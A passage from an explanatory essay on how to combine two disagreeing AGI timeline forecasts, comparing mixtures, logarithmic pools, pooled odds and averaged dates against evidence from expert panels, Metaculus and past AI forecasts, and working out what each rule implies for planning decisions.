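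Angular combining was rarely the worst choice. In the test with three methods, it was significantly better than averaging the probabilities for 16 of the 24 hourly price series. For people who have no past outcomes to help them choose the angle, Taylor and Meng suggest 45°, halfway between the two rules. On the Covid data, an angle of 45° scored about the same as averaging the probabilities.

For a timeline, 45° is less neutral than it sounds, because the result depends on how far the chart extends. Taylor and Meng scale the horizontal axis to the same length as the vertical one and suggest that it reach at least the 99% point of every forecast. For the worked pair, the axis would have to run to about 2150. The nine years between the medians would then take up 7% of its length, and a 45° line passing near the medians would join points whose probabilities differ by only about six percentage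 points. The result would be very close to averaging the dates in calendar years. Ending the chart in 2050 would give the probabilities more influence.

None of these tests included the logarithmic pool. It gives the same result as averaging the quantiles when the forecasts are bell curves of equal width, so Cooke's results are a reason to be cautious about the logarithmic pool too, at least when the forecasters are as overconfident as his experts.

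### Crowds answering yes-or-no questions

The best evidence for pooling the odds comes from a different kind of question. *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää et al., 2014) compared the rules on 69 questions about world politics, answered by some 1,300 people. Pooling the odds scored better than taking the average or median probability. Raising the pooled odds to a power above one, which moves the answer further from 50%, did better still. An older experiment by Seaver (1978), in which 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions, found little difference between the rules. But the individual probabilities all lay between 5% and 95%, where the rules seldom differ much.

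A later comparison on the forecasting platform Metaculus covered 847 resolved questions, typically with about 80 forecasters each. These are the log losses, for which lower is better:

| Rule | All forecasters equal | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged probabilities | 0.438 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.417 | 0.380 |
| Pooled odds | 0.409 | 0.370 |

Pooling the odds scores better than averaging the probabilities in both columns, but the choice of weights matters more than the choice of rule. Averaged probabilities with recency weights do better than pooled odds without them. For two AGI forecasts, this suggests checking that both are up to date before deciding how to combine them.

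Mennen objects that these comparisons may show only that the crowds were underconfident. For two forecasters, pooling the odds always gives an answer at least as far from 50% as averaging the probabilities does, and with crowds it usually does too. If the crowd is underconfident, any rule that moves its answers away from 50% will look good. A further test on Metaculus data was meant to separate this effect from the merits of the rules themselves, by moving each rule's answers away from 50% by the amount that gave the best score. The two rules then tied under squared error, and pooling the odds kept a small lead under log loss, so most of its original advantage had disappeared. The remaining lead fits the earlier argument that pooling the odds makes better use of very small probabilities.

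By Metaculus's own measure, its crowd forecasts have also become better calibrated, going from 22% underconfident before 2020 to 4% afterwards. In a comparison covering about 200 of the later questions, pooled odds, the median and pooled odds made more extreme were nearly indistinguishable. Newer data from several platforms suggest that good calibration is not unusual. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. The article doesn't mention any comparison of pooling rules, but a crowd that is already calibrated has little to gain from a rule that makes its forecasts more extreme.

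These results conflict less with Cooke's than they appear to. A timeline is a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each year, and moving every answer away from 50% narrows the whole curve. This helps a large crowd whose members each know a little and whose average is too close to 50%, but it hurts a panel of ten specialists who are each overconfident. The economists fall in between, and they disagree so little that the rule makes almost no difference.

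### How narrow AI forecasts have been

Two AGI forecasters who disagree by a factor of four are more like Cooke's experts than like a Metaculus crowd, because they are few, they disagree a lot, and they have no past AGI dates from which to learn how wide their intervals should be. Unlike Cooke's experts, however, many AGI forecasters already state very wide intervals, as the original pair do. The choice between pooling rules depends on whether those intervals are wide enough, and the closest available evidence is people's record of forecasting AI progress over shorter periods.

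The AI Futures Project had the most striking miss. Even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the project's August 2026 distributions, gave less than a 4% probability to the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues reported less than three months later.

No averaging within the group would have prevented this. If the highest probability that anyone in the group gives an outcome is below 4%, any average of the group's probabilities or odds will also put it below 4%. A mixture is wider than its components only because they disagree, so it does not protect against an error they all share. These distributions also came from one model with different settings, which makes a shared error more likely.

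The size of the August forecasts' error is uncertain because nobody has measured the speed-up directly. The figure of 1.7 is an inference from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and would not have been surprised by an overall figure of 1.3 or 3. If the overall figure were 1.3, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2, and the forecasts would have missed by much less. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the benchmark-based estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found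 most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even if the figure is right, events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 4% chance happen one time in 25, and people write about failed forecasts more often than about those that came out as expected. The miss is still evidence that the distributions were too narrow, because such a result is much more likely when they are. It would be stronger evidence as part of a complete record of the group's forecasts.

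Todd's October 2026 scoring of AI forecasts comes closer to such a record. Three of his formal forecasts from 2025 have so far stayed within his intervals, and two missed. In one miss, he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In the other, he expected AI to score 23% on a coding benchmark by the end of 2026, but it had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

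Two misses out of five do not by themselves show that his intervals were too narrow. He made the forecasts for the same expert panel whose early waves asked for 25% and 75% points. If his intervals ran between those points, he should have expected about half of the outcomes to fall outside them. The size of the misses and their shared direction are stronger evidence. But the benchmark forecasts all depend on how fast AI improves in general, so the five amount to fewer than five independent tests.

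Forecasters made a larger error about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. Someone with a median wait of 29 years and the worked pair's standard deviation of 1 log-year would have given about a 1 in 400 chance of a solution that soon. To give it even a 10% chance, they would have needed a standard deviation of about 2.2 log-years.

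Most of the groups that Todd scored expected slower progress than occurred. A mixture of their forecasts would have made the same error, though less confidently than a forecast made by averaging their dates. The leaders of AI companies expected progress slightly too soon, and what they predicted within six months usually took between six and 18. A mixture that included both the leaders and the slower groups would therefore have put a reasonable probability on what happened. When two AGI forecasters disagree, the wider spread of a mixture is more useful if they come from opposing camps than if they work with the same model.

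Todd's explanation of his early errors also bears on the choice of pooling rule. At the beginning of 2025, it was unclear whether AI would stay on the faster trend that had begun in 2024 or return to the slower one before it. His forecasts often fell halfway between the two, in effect averaging the answers of two rival models, but progress stayed on the faster trend. A mixture would have done better here because it would have kept some probability around the faster trend. If progress had settled at an intermediate pace, the example would have favoured averaging.

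The record suggests that AI forecasts have been too narrow, which favours the mixture over the logarithmic pool and over averaging the dates. It does not show that the mixture widens them by the right amount. The record also shows a bias in one direction, which no equal-weight rule corrects. If both forecasters are too late for the same reason, a wider curve gives the early years more probability, but its median will still be too late.

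### What short-range scores leave open

The scored forecasts mostly looked days, weeks or a few years ahead. A forecaster can misjudge benchmark scores badly and still be right about the economy. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on growth or employment by now, and there have been none. Errors in forecasting benchmark scores may therefore be better evidence about forecasts of AGI milestones based mainly on what AI can do than about those based on how many jobs it could take over.

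We can also test forecasts before AGI arrives by measuring how much they change. The squared changes in a calibrated forecaster's central estimate, measured in log-years from a fixed starting date, should add up, on average, to no more than the initial variance, because each change resolves some of the original uncertainty. In mid-August 2026, Kokotajlo's median wait for a Superhuman AI Researcher was about 28 months. By 10 November, he thought it likely to arrive by the end of 2027, about 16 months after the August forecast. That is a change of at least 0.55 log-years, or 0.3 when squared. If he started with a variance of 1, as in the worked pair, he could expect about three changes of that size in total, and this one took less than three months. One large revision may reflect unusually informative news, but a few more like it would suggest that the original forecast was too narrow.

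AGI's arrival will do little to show which pooling rule was best. If the worked pair's milestone arrives at any time between the end of 2027 and the end of 2062, the mixture and the logarithmic pool will have given that date similar probabilities, neither more than 1.5 times the other. Getting 20 to 1 evidence in favour of the better rule would take around 70 or 80 unrelated milestones on which two forecasters had disagreed in the same way.

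## What each rule says about the years that plans depend on

Most plans depend on how likely AGI is by a particular date, rather than on the median forecast. A government may want to know whether AGI is likely before the next election, and a student may want to know whether it is likely before she finishes a PhD. The table gives the combined probabilities for the pair of forecasts in the original example. The last column assumes that the forecasters share no evidence and both started from a prior that was flat in log-years.

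| AGI arrives | Mixture | Logarithmic pool | Pooled odds, year by year | Averaged dates, in calendar years | Multiplied forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 7.1% | 3.7% | 3.1% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| By the end of 2028 | 19% | 14% | 12% | 9% | 6% |
| By the end of 2030 | 37% | 34% | 33% | 26% | 28% |
| By the end of 2036 | 66% | 70% | 71% | 61% | 76% |
| After 2056 | 9.5% | 5.4% | 4.6% | 8.3% | 1.1% |

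The mixture and the logarithmic pool both have a median at the end of 2032, and their cumulative probabilities never differ by more than six percentage points. Few planners would notice the difference near the median. At the two ends, however, the mixture gives almost twice the logarithmic pool's probability, both for AGI by the end of 2027 and for AGI after 2056.

An equal-weight mixture, unlike a geometric average, always gives an outcome at least half the probability that either forecaster gives it. For example, the late forecaster gives AGI an 18% chance of arriving after 2056, so the mixture gives it at least 9%.

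Averaging the dates in calendar years makes every wait for AGI 25% longer than in the logarithmic pool. This method therefore gives early arrival the lowest probability of the four averages, but it gives the years after 2056 nearly as much probability as the mixture does.

The choice of rule matters much more when the forecasters are confident. In the narrow pair, the early forecaster gives AGI a 21% chance by the end of 2028 and the late forecaster gives it about 0.02%. The mixture gives 10.4% and the logarithmic pool 1.4%. Pooling the odds year by year gives 0.7%, averaging the dates gives 0.4%, and multiplying the forecasts gives 0.1%. The gap is similar for late dates, where the mixture gives a 7.7% chance of AGI after 2046 and the logarithmic pool gives 0.8%.

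### Averaging what a plan is worth

A planner who can say what a plan would be worth for each possible arrival date can work out its expected value under each forecast, by multiplying each year's value by its probability and adding up the results. In a mixture, each year's probability is the average of the two forecasters' probabilities. The plan's expected value is therefore also the average of theirs:

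E_mixture(V) = ½ E_early(V) + ½ E_late(V)

No other rule gives this result for every plan. Consider a plan that pays $1 if AGI arrives by a certain date and nothing otherwise. Its expected value in dollars is the probability of arrival by that date, so a rule that always averages the expected values must also average the probabilities. Other rules can match the mixture for particular plans. If a plan earns the same amount each year until AGI arrives, its expected value depends only on the mean wait, which is 12.4 years for both the mixture and the averaged dates.

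The planner can value the plan under each forecast and average the two results, without drawing the combined curve. Averaging earlier in the calculation can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a constant 20% chance each year and another gives it 2%, so the expected waits are 5 and 50 years. The average wait is 27.5 years. Averaging the yearly chances instead, and applying the resulting 11% to every year, gives a wait of only about 9 years. The 11% is right for the first year, but each year without AGI should shift weight towards the forecaster who said 2%.

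Someone who combines the forecasts by a rule other than averaging the probabilities can also end up choosing a plan that both forecasters think is a bad idea. Suppose a plan costs $45 and returns $100 if AGI arrives in 2030–2038. Both forecasters give those years a 42% chance, so both expect to lose about $3. The expected return is $51 under the logarithmic pool, $50 with averaged dates, $54 with pooled odds and $67 with multiplied forecasts, so anyone using one of those rules would go ahead.

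*A Dutch Book argument for linear pooling* (2018) proves that every rule except a weighted average of the probabilities has this problem for some set of forecasts and bets. If each forecast is plotted as a point, with one coordinate for each year's probability, the weighted averages of two forecasts form the straight line between them. If a combined forecast lies off that line, a flat surface can separate it from the line, and the direction of that surface gives the stakes for a set of bets that the combined forecast considers fair and both forecasters expect to lose. Elkin and Pettigrew credit a general version of the result to Philippe Mongin in 1995. The proof works for any weights, including 90:10, so it supports averaging the probabilities but not equal weights in particular.

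The argument depends on the assumption that a planner should never overrule a preference both forecasters share. That seems doubtful when each forecaster knows something the other doesn't. In Neyman's example, a monster is under one of three beds. Both experts gave the third bed 49.98%, so both would refuse to pay $60 for a bet returning $100 if the monster was there. Someone who had heard both reports should accept the bet, because between them the experts had looked under the other two beds and found nothing. For AGI forecasters who have mostly read the same things, a shared preference is harder to dismiss.

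The guarantee also covers only choices between two options, as a reader of *A Dutch Book argument for linear pooling* pointed out. Suppose one plan pays $100 if AGI arrives by the end of 2032, another pays $100 if it arrives later, and a third pays $60 in either case. The early forecaster values them at $76, $24 and $60, and would choose the first. The late forecaster values them at $24, $76 and $60, and would choose the second. Under the mixture, they are worth $50, $50 and $60, so the third is best. This seems reasonable for a hedge, which often isn't any forecaster's first choice.

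A more serious limit is that the forecasters must agree on what each outcome is worth. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of two people with opposite tastes deciding whether to see a film that is either a nature documentary or a heist movie. Each thinks there is a 75% chance that it is the kind they like, worth 3 to them, and a 25% chance that it is the kind they dislike, worth −5. Both value the trip at 1 and prefer it to staying at home, which is worth 0. Averaging their probabilities gives each kind of film a 50% chance, which makes the trip worth −1 to either of them. Two funders could be in the same position over a grant if one expects AGI early and thinks the grant will help only in that case, while the other expects AGI late and thinks it will help only then.

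*My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* makes the same recommendation as Epoch AI's review, which is to average forecasts from rival models and pool the odds otherwise. The choice of rule then depends on where the forecasts came from, not on how people will use them. This is hard to reject outright, because a planner who believes that the pooled odds are the best estimate of when AGI will arrive has no good reason to switch to the mixture just because there is money to spend. The expected-value argument is more useful to someone who hasn't yet settled on a rule.

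### A project that takes five years

Suppose a project starts at the end of 2026, takes five years and is useful only if it finishes before AGI arrives. The early forecaster gives it a 30% chance of finishing in time and the late forecaster gives it 81%. The combined chance is 56% with the mixture, 57% with the logarithmic pool, 58% with the pooled odds, 60% with the multiplied forecasts and 66% with the averaged dates.

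Under the mixture, the slow project is a better choice than a quick one that is certain to finish in time only if it is at least about 1.8 times as valuable. The threshold is 1.75 times under the logarithmic pool and 1.5 times if one averages the dates. It is 3.3 times under the early forecast and only 1.2 times under the late one. A planner who trusted only one forecaster could therefore make a much larger mistake than one who combined both forecasts by the wrong rule.

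With the narrow pair, the mixture still gives a 56% chance of finishing in time, because the early forecaster's probability falls to 15% while the late forecaster's rises to 96%. The logarithmic pool now gives 64%, and averaging the dates gives 79%.

The logarithmic pool gives projects shorter than six years a better chance of finishing in time than the mixture does, and longer projects a worse one. For example, a twenty-year effort to build up an academic field has a 17% chance under the mixture and 11% under the logarithmic pool.

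These figures measure only whether the project finishes before AGI, not how long before. But a training programme or a new institution probably does some good in every year that it operates. If we count the years between the end of the five-year project and the arrival of AGI, the early forecaster expects 1.9 years of use and the late forecaster 15. The mixture gives 8.5 years, the averaged dates 8.1 and the logarithmic pool 5.9. The mixture and the logarithmic pool give nearly the same probability that the project finishes in time, but very different expected years of use, because much of the expected use comes from the small chance of a very long wait for AGI.

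### Hedging against an early arrival

Ord's Forethought essay on broad timelines is mainly about planning. He warns against two mistakes he considers common in policy. One is treating uncertainty as permission to assume the most convenient credible date, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, which he thinks is unlikely to happen until it is too late for anything but crude responses.

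Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by giving short timelines somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for them. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should do much more of this, but that people who already work on AI risk may be doing too much of it, to the point of betting on an early date. He wants their combined efforts to include some slow projects, such as founding organizations, doing foundational research and training students.

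Ord uses the example of a book, which he thinks needs about five years from the first plan to a real effect on the world. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. The late forecaster in the worked pair would get about the same figure, but under the mixture the book would keep only 56%. Ord also guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

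Ord divides Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast by US presidential term to show the danger of planning around a single date. The forecast gave a 28% chance of expert-level AI in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Planning only for the most likely term would have ignored almost two thirds of the probability. For the worked pair, the mixture gives AGI chances of 19%, 31%, 16% and 34% in the same periods, and the logarithmic pool gives 14%, 36%, 20% and 30%, so Ord's warning holds under either rule. For the narrow pair, the logarithmic pool gives only a 1.4% chance of AGI in the current term, which makes preparing for AGI in that term much harder to justify.

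Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in a comment that he agreed with much of the essay but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. He gave three reasons:

- Work on short timelines has more leverage. Fewer people are doing it, the risks are greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles the present one.
- Short timelines are likely enough to deserve the attention. He gave full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five.
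- Work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AGI arrives later, whereas work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AGI arrives soon.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) had already disputed the first reason. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. By two people's rough estimates, a future without an AI takeover is 29% and 54% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, largely because a small group is less likely to seize power. Someone trying to prevent a takeover should then concentrate on the 2027 case only if they could reduce the risk by correspondingly more there. The note suggests that experienced researchers who can start at once probably could, while funders would do better to focus closer to 2035. People working to improve the future in other ways might focus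 on 2045. Both people say their estimates could easily have come out the other way on a different day.

The note multiplies the leverage of each scenario by its probability but doesn't specify the probabilities, which depend on the pooling rule. Suppose someone has to choose between work that helps only if AGI arrives by the end of 2028 and work that helps only if it arrives later. For the worked pair, the early work is the better choice under the mixture if it has at least 4.3 times as much leverage as the other work. The threshold rises to 6.4 times under the logarithmic pool and 9.7 times if the dates are averaged. If Greenblatt is right that work on short timelines carries over to longer ones, the thresholds are lower. They halve if the early work would do half as much good as the other work when AGI arrives late.

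Greenblatt also says that when he takes other people's views into account, his forecast becomes a bit wider and its median moves later, but his probability for very short timelines rises. He thinks none of this makes much difference to his conclusions. Averaging with a single, later forecaster would not have all three effects. When the early forecaster in the worked pair adopts the mixture, the curve widens and the median moves later, but the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 drops from 14% to 7%. For the chance of very early arrival to rise, some of the people Greenblatt listens to must think it likelier than he does. A mixture of forecasts from both sides of his own could produce all three changes.

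He usually publishes figures close to his view before this adjustment, so that people don't defer to one another in a circle. This also makes his figures easier to pool, since they contain less of what other forecasters have said.

### When the choice of rule changes a decision

Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and saves $20 million if AGI arrives by the end of 2028. It is worth buying if the chance of AGI by then is above 5%. For the original pair, all five rules give a chance of at least 6%, so a planner should buy it whichever rule they use. For the narrow pair, the expected saving is $2.1 million under the mixture, $280,000 under the logarithmic pool, and even less under the other three rules. Only a planner who uses the mixture, which averages the probabilities, would buy the precaution in that case.

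The choice of rule changes a yes-or-no decision only if the plan's break-even probability lies between the probabilities the rules produce. That is unlikely for plans that depend on whether AGI arrives by about 2032, if both forecasters are as unsure as the original pair and the choice is between the mixture and a rule that pools the odds. It is more likely for precautions against AGI in the next year or two, for investments that pay off mainly after several decades, and for any plan based on two confident forecasts that contradict each other.

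Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a more cautious principle, under which a group pays no more for a bet than its least optimistic member would. This keeps the group from buying anything a member expects to regret, but it works badly for precautions. In the narrow pair, the early forecaster values the $20 million saving at more than $4 million, but the late forecaster values it at about $3,400, so the group would go without protection.

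When forecasts are as broad as the original pair, a single revision can matter more than the choice of rule. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a little under 30%, and called his guesses unstable. For the original pair, the mixture and the logarithmic pool differ by only five percentage points for the same date. For the narrow pair, they differ by a factor of more than seven, so even a revision as large as Greenblatt's might matter less than the choice of rule.
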